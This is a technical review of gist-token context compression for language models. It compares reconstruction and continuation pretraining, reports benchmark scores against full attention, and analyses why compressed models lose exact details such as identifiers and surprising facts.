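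These results fit the idea that the decoder fills in likely text, but they aren't conclusive. A model trained only on random characters has had no reason to learn to use its context, so it may be unable to read gist tokens. One finding by Lv and colleagues also doesn't fit the idea well. Texts that were hard for the compressor to predict were reconstructed less accurately, as expected, but how hard they were for the decoder to predict made no clear difference.

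### Whether reconstruction is necessary

Ge and colleagues found that both pretraining objectives, reconstruction and continuation, helped slightly. ICAE pretrained on both won 36.4% of comparisons and lost 28.5% against a version pretrained only on reconstruction. Against one pretrained only on continuation, it won 35.1% and lost 24.9%. Pretraining itself made a much larger difference, as the pretrained version won 60.4% of comparisons and lost 9.5% against one with no pretraining.

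Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors*, argue that reconstruction training can do harm because a compressor that must reproduce everything will use some of its limited space for text that no one needs. *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the similar objection that reconstruction training is based on the assumption that the vectors can losslessly replace the document, whatever the question.

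SAC, built by Liu and colleagues, pretrains only on continuation. It takes the middle token of each short stretch of text, adds a learned vector that marks it as a gist token, and saves its keys and values at every layer. The reasoning for using existing tokens is that they already have meanings to build on, whereas new ones would have to be learned from scratch. During compression, all tokens can attend in both directions, so a gist token can also collect information from the words after it.

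Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions, after training each compressor on question answering. The average F1 scores were as follows, compared with 71.5 for a model that read the full text:

| System and pretraining | 5× | 15× | 51× |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, continuation only | 63.6 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| SAC, both | 62.0 | 51.7 | 44.7 |
| SAC, reconstruction only | 56.6 | 49.9 | 44.0 |
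| 500xCompressor, continuation only | 53.2 | 49.8 | 44.5 |
| 500xCompressor, both | 55.3 | 49.4 | 43.2 |

Adding reconstruction training made SAC worse at every compression ratio. It helped 500xCompressor at 5× and hurt it slightly at 15× and 51×, which makes sense if storing everything is only practical when there is plenty of space. The version of SAC trained only on reconstruction reproduced text almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 99.9, but gave the worst answers of the three versions. So a decoder may reproduce a passage from gist tokens and still have trouble using them to answer a question about it.

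Liu and colleagues also argue that reconstruction interferes with learning to predict because the gradients of the two losses, the directions in which each loss pushes the weights, become almost perpendicular early in training. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because a small step perpendicular to the other loss's gradient barely changes that loss, so it wastes effort but doesn't undo anything.

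The experiment was also much smaller than the original. Liu and colleagues pretrained for 20,000 steps of 16 examples each, while Ge and colleagues pretrained for 200,000 steps of 256, or 160 times as many examples. In the smaller experiment, ICAE's reconstructions had a BLEU score of only 12. Reconstruction may help only after longer training.

In *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a decoder could recover the original text from the gist tokens of several existing compressors, and found that compressors with worse recovery also answered questions worse. This link runs in the opposite direction to SAC's results but doesn't contradict them. A better design may improve both reconstruction and answers by preserving more of everything, while extra training on reconstruction can still make a given design use its space badly.

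Most developers have kept reconstruction in some form. *When Less is More* (2026) trains with both losses and says the prevalent set-up is one like this, where a decoder restores the text from the compressor's vectors. *LatentPress* (2026) combines reconstruction with a KL term, the measure that context distillation minimizes. *REFRAG* (2025) uses reconstruction as a warm-up. Its developers found that training on the full task from the start didn't lower perplexity, even for reconstruction itself, so their model first learns to restore a short chunk from a single vector and then works up to many chunks. According to *CLaRa* (2025), the developers of PISCO, an earlier system, suggested that pretraining as a whole adds little when there are enough questions and answers to train on, but CLaRa's own results improved with a pretraining task aimed more closely at useful content.

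None of SAC's tests requires recalling an arbitrary string. The questions are about ordinary articles and web pages, and the answers are mostly short phrases such as names, which a decoder can often partly guess. SAC therefore shows that a compressor can learn to answer such questions without reconstruction training, but not that it can learn precise recall that way. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) reports that compressors trained on prediction alone often lose exact strings.

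## Gist tokens against full attention, task by task

The AutoCompressors, ICAE and SAC papers each used different tests, so it's hard to tell from their results how much compression hurts performance in general. In a paper published at ACL in July 2025, Deng and colleagues trained three compression designs on the same model and data and compared them with full attention on seven kinds of long-context task. The best design came close to full attention at answering questions from retrieved passages, but got less than half of full attention's score at recalling exact strings.

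### The three designs

Deng and colleagues sort compressors by two choices. One is what the model saves for each gist token, either its last hidden state or its keys and values at every layer. The other is where the gist tokens go. Appended gist tokens come after a whole segment, while interleaved ones sit at even intervals among its tokens. With four-token segments and 2× compression, the first segment looks like this:

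appended: x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄ G₁ G₂

interleaved: x₁ x₂ G₁ x₃ x₄ G₂

In both cases the model then drops x₁ to x₄ and keeps only what it saved for G₁ and G₂. Appended gist tokens can all attend to the whole segment, but an interleaved one can attend only to the tokens before it, so G₁ can't hold any information about x₃ or x₄.

The AutoCompressor and Mu and colleagues' gist model both append their gist tokens, but the first saves single vectors and the second saves keys and values. The third design also saves keys and values, but interleaves its gist tokens with the text. Deng and colleagues left out the fourth combination, interleaved tokens saved as single vectors, because it would be far too slow. Each vector is a last hidden state, which has to go back in at the bottom layer before later tokens can use it. With a gist token after every four tokens, a segment of 2,048 tokens would take 512 sequential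 passes through the model.

Interleaved placement comes from *Long Context Compression with Activation Beacon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The method keeps the original model's weights fixed and trains only a vector for the gist token (called a beacon token in the paper) and separate matrices for computing its queries, keys and values. The training objective is to predict the text that follows. Each segment gets a random compression ratio between 2 and 32, so one model can work at several ratios.

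With Qwen2-7B at 4× compression, Activation Beacon scored 40.5 on questions about a single document, compared with 41.0 for full attention with the same fine-tuning. Both scored 26.8 on summarization. When Zhang and colleagues moved the gist tokens to the end of each segment, the question-answering score fell to 35.2. At 8× compression, Activation Beacon cut the time to answer a first question about a 128K context from 4.4 to 2.4 seconds. *Simplified Sparse Attention via Gist Tokens* (2026) still uses Activation Beacon as a baseline.

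### The scores

Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B each on another 3 billion tokens of general text, with a larger share of long documents than usual. They used a 16K-token context split into segments of 2,048 tokens, and randomly chose a compression ratio of 4, 8, 16 or 32 for each example. Both are base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions.

Most of the tests come from *HELMET*, a benchmark by Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024). In the retrieval task, the model answers a factual question from a stack of Wikipedia passages, most of which don't contain the answer. In reranking, it puts passages in order of relevance to a search query. In many-shot learning, it works out how to sort short texts into numbered categories from a long list of examples. Synthetic recall combines four tests of finding an arbitrary number or identifier among many similar ones.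 These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B with interleaved gist tokens:

| Task | Full attention | 4× | 8× | 16× | 32× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from retrieved passages | 61.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 55.4 | 53.1 |
| Questions about long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 37.6 |
| Summarization | 23.8 | 21.0 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| Code completion | 66.1 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| Many-shot learning | 62.3 | 70.6 | 68.1 | 49.3 | 36.4 |
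| Reranking | 39.9 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| Synthetic recall | 93.9 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 13.8 | 11.9 |

At 4× compression, the gist-token model lost about 2% of its score on retrieved passages, 12% on summarization, 41% on reranking and 57% on synthetic recall. The extra training didn't cause these losses, because a full-attention model with the same training still scored 38.5 on reranking and 91.0 on synthetic recall.

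The memory saving is also smaller than the compression ratio suggests. The model compresses a segment only after reading all of it, so up to 2,048 tokens at the end of a 16K input are still uncompressed when it starts to answer. At 4×, the cache can hold 3,584 gist tokens and 2,048 ordinary ones, which makes it about 2.9 times smaller than the full cache.

The appended designs did much worse. Neither scored above 5.2 on reranking or 14.2 on synthetic recall at any compression ratio, and they hardly improved with eight times as many gist tokens, at 4× instead of 32×. Saving keys and values instead of single vectors stores 16 times as much data in this model, but at 4× it raised the average over the seven tasks by only 1.6 points. Interleaving the same number of gist tokens raised the average by about another 15 points. On average, interleaved gist tokens at 32× did as well as appended ones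 with keys and values at 4×.

One likely reason is that appended gist tokens all start from the same vector and can attend to the same text, so the model has to learn how to divide the text among them. By contrast, an interleaved gist token comes right after the few tokens it has to cover. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model has trouble learning to use the capacity of appended gist tokens.

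The worst scores on synthetic recall are all between 11 and 14, whatever the design or compression ratio. These scores may come mostly from the uncompressed text at the end of the input. That text makes up as much as an eighth of the input, and a model that could find only the strings in it would score about 12.5%. Deng and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, the weakest compressors recalled almost nothing from their gist tokens.

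The results for Activation Beacon seem to contradict these. In a test with three sentences hidden in 128K tokens of text, it scored 9.70 out of 10 on the first question at 8× compression, and full attention scored 9.75. But that test is much easier than Deng and colleagues' tests, which require an exact string and surround it with other strings of the same kind. ChatGPT graded the answers in the Activation Beacon test from 1 to 10, which allows partial credit. Yen and colleagues also found that most models they tested got either nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong on the original needle test.

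Training accounts for some of the difference too. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on long texts with questions and answers. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned an interleaved model on similar data, its synthetic recall at 4× rose from 54.1 to 66.3. (They don't explain why it started at 54.1 and not 40.6, the score in their main comparison.)

At 4× compression, the interleaved gist-token design did better on every task than all four methods Deng and colleagues tried for evicting entries from the cache. The best eviction method scored 22.8 on synthetic recall. The eviction methods involved no extra training, though, and had to choose what to keep before seeing the question, which is when eviction works worst.

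### Perplexity and reasoning

Perplexity barely reflects the loss of recall. On Proof-Pile, a collection of mathematical texts, the perplexity gap between interleaved gist tokens at 4× compression and full attention was only 0.1, although synthetic recall fell by more than half. The designs ranked in the same order as on the long-context tasks.

Deng and colleagues also ran four tests that don't need a long context, adding worked examples to give the model something to compress. On general knowledge, school mathematics and common sense, the interleaved model stayed within a point of full attention, even at 32× compression. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning problems, it scored 59.2 at 4× and 55.0 at 32×, against 64.8 for full attention.

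They attribute this to the length of solutions to BBH problems, which often run to several hundred tokens. The model may have to compress part of its own reasoning before it has finished, and mistakes build up. The other three tests need only a few dozen tokens of reasoning.

The worked examples suggest another explanation. With two examples and no compression, full attention scored 59.0 on BBH and the interleaved model 59.5. With eight examples, full attention rose to 64.8, but the interleaved model, which had to compress some of them, stayed at 59.2. So the whole gap at 4× could come from the compressed model getting no benefit from the extra examples. On the mathematics test, full attention gained almost nothing from extra examples (50.9 with two and 51.2 with sixteen), so there was little benefit to lose through compression. At higher ratios, the compressed model's BBH score drops below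 what it got with two examples, so losing the benefit of the extra examples can't be the only problem there.

### One document, three questions

Why does the same compression hardly affect one task and ruin another? Take a short invented document:

*A cooling unit with the serial number QX7-40918-B leaked at the Halden warehouse on Monday. Staff moved the vaccines to another fridge and saved them all. Brandt repairs units in the north, and Orme repairs those in the south. Halden is in the north.*

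Suppose the gist tokens keep the events and the names but lose the last few digits of the serial number and the fact that Halden is in the north.

When asked to summarize the document, the model can still write "A cooling unit leaked at the Halden warehouse, but staff saved the vaccines." A summary this short doesn't need either of the lost details. ROUGE-L scoring is also lenient. If the model wrote "lost" instead of "saved", 12 of the 13 words would still match, and the summary would score 0.92 despite reporting the opposite outcome.

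When asked for the serial number, the model might answer QX7-40981-B, which looks right but scores zero. It can't recover the missing digits from the rest of the document or from general knowledge.

To answer which company should repair the unit, the model needs both the region Halden is in and the company that covers that region. If each fact had an 80% chance of surviving compression, independently of the other, both would survive only 64% of the time. The model could still guess, and with two companies it would be right half the time. If the warehouse were in Edinburgh and the company worked across Britain, the model wouldn't need the lost sentence about its region, because the fact that Edinburgh is in the north is already stored in the model's weights.

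Reranking is hard on all these counts. The model receives a query and several passages, each with an ID, and has to list the IDs of the ten most relevant, best first. It needs to judge every passage, compare them, and copy the IDs exactly. The score, NDCG@10, gives more credit for relevant passages near the top, so losing the content of a few passages can spoil the order. A wrong ID earns nothing, even if the model judged the passage correctly. The model can use general knowledge to predict what a relevant passage would look like, but not to work out its ID. Full attention scored only 39.9, so the task is difficult for this model even without compression. *GistRank* (2026), which uses gist tokens to represent passages for ranking, argues that earlier work on compression overlooked comparisons between passages.

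Many-shot learning also uses nearly the whole input, but several examples illustrate each category, so the model can lose some of them and still learn the category. It can't rely on the category names, because Yen and colleagues replaced them with arbitrary numbers. Compression raised the score from 62.3 to 70.6, and it isn't clear why. The full-attention model with the same extra training scored 60.0, so training alone doesn't explain the gain. The gain didn't carry over to other models. With Qwen2-7B the scores were almost equal (67.5 with compression and 67.1 without), and with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B compression lowered the score from 72.6 to 67.9.

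The stable scores on long documents are less encouraging than they look, because many of the answers are probably missing from the text the model sees. The documents are novels, typically more than 160K tokens long, and *HELMET* shortens them by cutting off the end. A 16K context holds roughly the first tenth. Full attention can't find the missing answers either, so compression can't make those questions any harder. Some of the questions are also multiple choice, so a model can sometimes guess the right answer.

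### Why summarization scores miss lost detail

In their December 2024 preprint, Deng and colleagues called gist-token compression "near-lossless" on tasks involving retrieved passages, long documents and summarization. In the published abstract, they changed this to "only slight performance loss" and named only the first two tasks, though the scores hadn't changed. The published abstract therefore doesn't support the common claim that gist tokens preserve what a summary needs and lose only exact details.

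The summarization score falls from 23.8 to 21.0 at 4× compression and to 16.7 at 8×, a loss of 30%. After that it hardly moves, reaching 16.3 at 16× and 16.1 at 32×, while reranking falls from 14.5 at 8× to 3.1 at 32×. A score of 16 or 17 may be roughly what a model gets with very little usable memory of the text, so the plateau is weak evidence that the information needed for a summary survives heavy compression. Appended single vectors, a weaker design, scored between 17.5 and 17.8 on summarization from 8× to 32×, higher than the interleaved design, although their synthetic recall was only about 11.

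With Qwen2-7B, appended single vectors at 4× compression scored slightly higher than full attention on summarization (19.3 against 19.0) but far lower on synthetic recall (12.1 against 81.8). The compressed model probably retained less information from the documents, and the summarization metric probably didn't measure that loss.

That metric was ROUGE, and Yen and colleagues had already replaced it for these two collections of novels and legal documents. In their version, GPT-4o breaks the reference summary into claims and checks how many the model's summary supports. It also checks each sentence of the model's summary against the reference, and a summary that isn't fluent gets zero.

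ROUGE-L and claim checking can give very different results. On summaries of legal documents in a 16K context, Llama-3.2-1B scored 22.0 on ROUGE-L and GPT-4o, a far stronger model, scored 22.7. With claim checking, they scored 16.8 and 47.9. Two summaries of a lawsuit share a lot of vocabulary even if one gets the ruling wrong. Deng and colleagues used data from *HELMET* but scored the summaries with ROUGE, so their results don't show how many facts survived. Even claim checking would miss a lost serial number if the reference summary didn't include it.

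Scores on retrieved passages can also hide losses because the model may already know the answer. *No Mean Feat* (2025) reports how well a model does with no context, which shows how much the text contributes. Deng and colleagues don't give such a score, but one of their eviction methods, StreamingLLM, comes fairly close to a no-context test. It keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so at 4× compression it discards about three quarters of the text. It found 22.8% of the strings in synthetic recall, about what one would expect from reading only the last quarter, yet it scored 48.1 on retrieved passages.

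Yen and colleagues varied the position of the passage with the answer and chose other passages that don't contain it, so StreamingLLM had usually deleted the passage it needed. It still got 78% of full attention's score, probably in large part from general knowledge, although one of the four question sets was limited to little-known subjects to reduce this effect. The 14% drop at 32×, from 61.8 to 53.1, therefore means that the gist model lost much more than 14% of what the passages contributed. This is less of a concern for the result at 4×, because 60.6 is far above StreamingLLM's score.

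Low scores on synthetic recall can overstate the harm from compression, since few people need a model to find one random identifier among hundreds. Yen and colleagues compared 35 models and found that none of the synthetic tests predicted performance on realistic tasks very reliably, with average rank correlations below 0.8. But reranking, which uses real queries and web pages, also gets worse, so the damage isn't confined to artificial tests.

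### Other models and longer texts

The results for Qwen2-7B follow the same pattern but are worse on the hard tasks. At 4×, interleaved gist tokens scored 54.8 on retrieved passages against 56.2 for full attention, 10.6 against 26.6 on reranking, and only 15.5 against 81.8 on synthetic recall. (The published rows for appended single vectors at 8× and 16× are identical to those for Llama, which looks like a copying error.)

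Deng and colleagues didn't train any model larger than 8 billion parameters, but they suggest that larger ones might lose less because more layers give a gist token more room. Their results only partly support this. Llama-3.2-3B lost more than the 8B model on retrieved passages and long documents, but it scored higher on synthetic recall at 4×, with 48.8 against 40.6.

The training may also have hurt the interleaved design's performance. Deng and colleagues chose one compression ratio for each training text, whereas Activation Beacon picks a new one for every segment. When Zhang and colleagues tried a single ratio per text, their score on single documents fell from 40.5 to 37.7. All three designs also compress the context at every layer, but *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that keeps full attention in one of every four layers.

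The main tests used contexts of at most 16K tokens, which is short by current standards. Deng and colleagues also tested an improved version of the interleaved model at 32K, still at 4× compression, and concluded that it continued to perform well. Its score on retrieved passages supports this, at 59.3 compared with 60.4 at 16K. But its synthetic recall score fell from 62.1 to 34.9, while full attention's fell only from 93.9 to 88.7.

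## Three ways compressed models lose detail: segment starts, surprising facts and long strings

Low scores on synthetic recall could mean that the gist tokens don't contain the missing strings, or that the model can't retrieve them. To investigate, Deng and colleagues tried to turn gist tokens back into text, then tested three situations in which compressed models seemed to fail. They used interleaved gist tokens, the design that had done best on the benchmarks.

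### Turning gist tokens back into text

In the probe, a separately trained decoder has to reproduce the original tokens from the gist token that replaced them (four tokens at 4× compression, 32 at 32×). Deng and colleagues measured reconstruction accuracy on PG19, a collection of old books.

The researchers trained two decoders because neither alone gives a clean measure of what the gist token contains. The strong one is an 8-billion-parameter language model with all its pretrained weights, so it gets some tokens right by guessing. The weak one has a single layer and can guess much less, but it may fail to recover information that the gist token does contain.

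In this table, the number of correct tokens is the accuracy multiplied by the number of tokens that each gist token replaces:

| Compression ratio | Strong decoder | Correct tokens per gist token | Weak decoder | Correct tokens per gist token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 77.3% | 3.1 | 53.9% | 2.2 |
| 8× | 39.9% | 3.2 | 19.2% | 1.5 |
| 16× | 19.3% | 3.1 | 9.6% | 1.5 |
| 32× | 10.0% | 3.2 | 5.1% | 1.6 |

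Deng and colleagues conclude that the gist tokens are a bottleneck and that at high compression ratios they keep only a vague idea of the text. The strong decoder's accuracy falls from 77.3% to 10.0% as the ratio rises, but it gets about three tokens right per gist token at every ratio. A gist token therefore seems to hold about three tokens' worth of exact text, however much text it covers.

A less interesting explanation is that the decoder had to continue from its own output during scoring. Deng and colleagues don't say whether it saw the correct preceding tokens, but the 10% suggests that it didn't, since a model of this size can normally guess more than a tenth of the words in a book from the words before them. If it didn't, one missing word could misalign everything after it with the original text, and the three tokens might just be how far the decoder usually got before its first mistake.

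The probe probably also understates what the gist tokens contain together, because it reads them one at a time. A later gist token can attend to earlier text and may hold some of what is missing from the one before it. The compressor was also trained only to predict text, not to reconstruct it. ICAE, which was trained on reconstruction, restored ordinary passages almost perfectly at 4× compression.

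### The start of a segment

Deng and colleagues found the first failure, which they call "lost by the boundary", by averaging perplexity separately for each position in a segment. They left out the first segment because no gist tokens come before it. Perplexity was about the same at every position with full attention, but with compression it was high at the start of a segment and fell towards the end. At the start, the model has only gist tokens as context, while a thousand tokens later it also has a thousand ordinary tokens.

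To see whether this affects answers, they cut each prompt to its last k tokens. With 2,048-token segments, a prompt of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens makes the answer begin exactly at the start of a new segment, and the other lengths make it begin in the middle of one:

| Test | 1,024 | 2,048 (boundary) | 3,072 | 4,096 (boundary) | 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 49.8 | 31.9 | 49.1 | 31.8 | 49.7 |
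| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 57.0 | 41.3 | 61.6 | 43.8 | 61.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 31.2 | 20.3 | 31.8 | 19.7 | 32.9 |

Scores at the segment boundaries are about a third lower. Prompt length can't be the reason, because scores recover when the prompt is 1,024 tokens longer. Tasks with longer contexts follow the same pattern. The average score across retrieved passages, long documents and synthetic recall was 30.7 at 6,144 tokens (three full segments), 44.3 at 7,168 and 32.5 at 8,192 (four full segments).

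Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that boundaries harm the model's general language ability as well as its recall of specifics. The test can't really separate the two. When a prompt exactly fills its segments, the model has compressed all of it, including the question, before it starts to answer. To solve a mathematics problem, it then has to recover the numbers from gist tokens, so part of the drop may be a failure of precise recall.

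A developer could avoid that case by always leaving the end of the prompt uncompressed. Long answers are harder to protect because they can cross a segment boundary partway through. A 300-token answer that starts at a random point in a 2,048-token segment has about a 15% chance of doing so.

The boundary effect may also help explain why the gist tokens are poor. In *UniGist*, a follow-up with the same lead author, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same rise in loss at the start of segments. Like Chevalier and colleagues, they suspect that nearby uncompressed text leaves the model little reason to learn to use gist tokens. Their attention weights showed that most tokens hardly attended to earlier segments, even in a needle test where those segments contained the relevant text. To address this, they trained the model without segments.

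Ordinary text gives a model plenty of opportunity to rely on nearby words. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much preceding text three language models needed to predict the next token. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough for 75–80% of the predictions. The first 96 positions make up less than 5% of a 2,048-token segment, so over the other 95% a compressed model can predict most tokens without its gist tokens. (The measurement covers only tokens that the models predicted correctly and confidently from the full text, so it leaves out many of the hard ones.)

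### Facts that don't fit the surrounding text

For the second failure, "lost if surprise", Deng and colleagues planted a sentence in a stack of passages from PopQA, a set of questions about little-known subjects. In their example, most of the passages are about John Peter Jukes, an English Catholic bishop, or people with similar names. The planted sentence is one of these:

- John Peter Jukes's special food is beef burger.
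- Mr. Tree's special food is beef burger.
- John Peter Jukes's special number is 51681396.
- Mr. Tree's special number is 51681396.

The model then has to say what the special food or number is. By that point, it has compressed the planted sentence, whichever version it was. Recall was as follows, in percent:

| Planted fact | 4× | 8× | 16× | 32× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, related subject | 89.8 | 50.7 | 26.0 | 19.6 |
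| Food, unrelated subject | 89.6 | 35.8 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Number, related subject | 84.5 | 69.2 | 26.3 | 17.2 |
| Number, unrelated subject | 84.4 | 59.0 | 20.9 | 16.6 |

At 4× compression, the subject made almost no difference. At 8×, changing only the name cut recall by 15 points for foods and 10 for numbers. At 32×, the model had lost most of the facts in every version, so there was little room for a difference. The compressor therefore seems to favour material that fits the main topic, but only when space is short.

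This is consistent with how the model was trained. If a passage is about Jukes, the next one is much more likely to mention Jukes again than Mr. Tree, so details about Jukes more often help the model predict it. According to *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of memory compression, a compressor that has to choose what to keep without knowing the question would be expected to lose exact recall sharply as space runs out.

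At 8× compression, however, the model recalled eight-digit numbers better than foods, whether or not the subject was related, even though such a number is far harder to predict than "beef burger". So surprise doesn't fully explain which details were lost. Numbers may be easier for the compressor to pick up because they stand out more in a page of biography.

The test also doesn't show that the compressor dropped the fact. To answer the question about Mr. Tree, the model needs his name as well as the food, because it uses the name to find the right sentence. Mr. Tree's name occurs only once in the passages, while Jukes's occurs throughout. If the gist tokens kept "beef burger" but lost "Mr. Tree", they would still contain the answer, but the model would have no way to connect it to the question.

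At 32× compression, the model still recalled about 17% of the numbers, which is better than the probe would suggest. It couldn't have guessed these numbers or read them from uncompressed text. Some may have been easier to store because they came just before a gist token, but Deng and colleagues don't report recall by position.

### Long strings

The third failure is "lost along the way", in which the model begins a string correctly and then goes wrong. Deng and colleagues asked models to recall a 32-digit identifier and checked how often the first 8 digits, the first 16 and all 32 were right:

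| Model | First 8 digits | First 16 | All 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved gist tokens | 77.3% | 52.5% | 38.2% |
| Full attention, best of three models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full attention, worst of three models | 82.6% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

The compressed model's accuracy falls by half between the first 8 digits and the whole identifier. This doesn't take a high error rate. After the first 8 digits there are six more blocks of four, and if the model copies each one correctly 89% of the time, then

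77.3% × 0.89⁶ ≈ 38%.

(At one point the paper describes the 77.3% as accuracy on the first four digits. That would leave seven more blocks, at about 90% each.)

The errors aren't spread that evenly, though. The model gets about 82% of blocks right between the 8th and 16th digits, and about 92% after that. This may be because the gist tokens store some identifiers well throughout and others badly. Most of the badly stored ones would already have gone wrong by the 16th digit, so the rest would be easier.

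The most informative comparison is with the worst full-attention model, which fails on 17.4% of identifiers but always goes wrong within the first 8 of the 32 digits. It has trouble finding the identifier but copies it easily once found.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) explain in *Repeat After Me* how a Transformer can copy a string by looking up the last few tokens it wrote. Suppose that an identifier contains 7c1e90b4d2f8 and the model has just written 90b4. Attention finds where 90b4 occurred earlier and reads off the d2f8 that followed. The model can then look up d2f8 in the same way, so the 30th digit is no harder than the 10th. They prove that a two-layer Transformer can copy very long strings this way. They also trained small models to copy, and these failed on strings with long repeated stretches. The method predicts this failure, because the lookup then finds two places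 to continue from.

Under full attention, the model can look up each piece of an identifier using that piece's own key and value. Compression removes those keys and values. For example, 4× compression spreads a 20-token identifier over five or six gist tokens, and the model has to unpack several pieces of the identifier from each gist token in the right order and move to the next one at the right moment.

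Still, the model copies better than the probe would suggest. The strong decoder's accuracy at 4× is 77.3%. If the model copied each of 20 tokens with that accuracy and the errors were independent, it would reproduce the whole string 0.6% of the time, but it actually does so 38.2% of the time. Either the errors cluster in certain strings or the model can read more from all its gist tokens together than a decoder can from one.

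### Two changes to the training

Deng and colleagues then tried two ways to improve recall. Both change only the training loss, so the finished model needs no more memory than before.

The first change adds a reconstruction loss for each gist token. At 4×, a small decoder receives one gist token and has to reproduce the four tokens before it:

L_AE = −(1/Nr) Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(xⱼ | gᵢ, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

gᵢ stands for the keys and values of gist token i, x₁ to x_r are the r tokens it replaces, and N is the number of gist tokens. Training adds this term to the usual prediction loss with a weight of 0.1. This method rebuilds each stretch of text from its own gist token, whereas ICAE rebuilds a whole passage from all its vectors at once.

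The decoder has only one layer so that it has to rely on the compressor. If a decoder can predict most of a passage by itself, training puts little pressure on the compressor to store it. *Less is More* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2021) showed this problem in text search by examining Optimus, a model that compresses a passage into one vector and rebuilds it with GPT-2. Optimus produced very similar vectors for randomly chosen long passages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). It was also worse at finding relevant passages than BERT, which had no such decoder. When Lu and colleagues used a three-layer decoder that could use only the two preceding tokens, search results became slightly better than BERT's.

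The second change gives more weight to tokens that depend on earlier segments. The original, uncompressed model predicts each token twice, once from the full context and once from the current segment alone, and the ratio of the two probabilities sets the weight:

Dᵢ = min( log [ P(xᵢ | full context) / P(xᵢ | current segment) ], γ )

wᵢ = exp(Dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Dⱼ)

If a name has a probability of 0.6 with the full context and 0.03 without it, the ratio is 20. A token with a probability of 0.9 either way has a ratio of 1, so the name counts 20 times as much in training, unless the cap γ limits it. (The published formula has the ratio upside down, which would favour the tokens that need earlier context least, but the explanation beside it makes the intention clear.)

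The idea comes from *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which compared predictions from a long context with predictions from a short one. In government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens became more than about seven times as likely with the long context. Across nine models, perplexity on all tokens barely correlated with scores on a long-context benchmark (−0.18), while perplexity on just the tokens that depended most on distant text correlated very strongly (−0.96).

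Synthetic recall improved as follows, compared with 93.9 for full attention:

| Training | 4× | 8× | 16× | 32× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.6 | 26.9 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| With reconstruction | 62.0 | 34.8 | 14.7 | 13.1 |
| With token weighting | 54.3 | 30.2 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| With both | 62.1 | 35.2 | 14.9 | 13.1 |

Together, the two changes closed about 40% of the gap to full attention at 4× compression, 12% at 8× and hardly any at 16×. Reconstruction produced almost all of the improvement at 4×, probably because it rewards the model for storing every detail. Token weighting helps preserve a detail only if the training text mentions it again later. On learning from many examples at 16×, token weighting raised the score from 49.3 to 55.5, while reconstruction slightly lowered it.

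At 4× compression, the two changes together raised the reranking score from 23.4 to 27.4, a smaller gain than for recall. Scores on retrieved passages and long documents barely changed. Reconstruction therefore seems to matter mainly for exact strings, which may be why it didn't help SAC, whose tests didn't include any.

The boundary effect shrank but didn't go away. With 2,048-token prompts, reconstruction raised the BBH score from 41.3 to 47.8, recovering about a third of the points lost to the boundary effect. On school mathematics, it raised the score from 31.9 to 34.3, recovering only about a seventh. Token weighting did slightly less well on both. Deng and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with Mr. Tree or the long identifiers, so it isn't clear how much the changes help with those failures.

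Reconstruction made each training step 9.8% longer. Token weighting made each step 0.6% longer when the original model made its predictions in advance, and 26.3% longer when it made them during training.

### Is it the training or the capacity?

At 4× compression, the original training clearly left capacity unused, because the improved model's recall score rose by half, to 62.1, with the same design and the same number of gist tokens. In *UniGist*, Deng and colleagues reached 91.3 at the same ratio, compared with 61.8 for Activation Beacon, though they started from a model that already followed instructions and trained it for longer.

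Other compressors also waste space. Ye and colleagues found that many of ICAE's gist tokens attended to the same parts of the text and ignored the same other parts, so they probably stored much of the same information.

The results at 16× are harder to interpret. One gist token has more than enough raw storage for 16 tokens. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so 16 tokens take 272 bits, while the keys and values of one gist token in Llama-3.1-8B take up about a million bits. If 16 tokens are still too many for one gist token, whatever the loss, the limit must lie in how much the compressor can write in one pass or how much the decoder can read back.

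The new training signal may also have been too weak at 16×. In the probe, a one-layer decoder recovered only about one and a half of the 16 tokens compressed into each gist token. If the decoder used in training was similarly limited, it would have done little to help the compressor store the other 14. A stronger decoder or longer training might do better, but Deng and colleagues didn't try either.

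Research on linear attention, a different kind of compressed memory, suggests that recall depends on both training and capacity. Linear attention replaces the growing KV cache with a memory of fixed size, and models that use it are also poor at recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained a single layer to memorize arbitrary pairs of tokens, and it recalled 3,442 out of 4,096 from a 16,000-token context. After ordinary training, language models with layers of the same size were much worse at recall than models with full attention. Only about 1.7% of the tokens in their sample of web text completed a rare pair that had occurred earlier in the same context, so ordinary training did little to reward recall.

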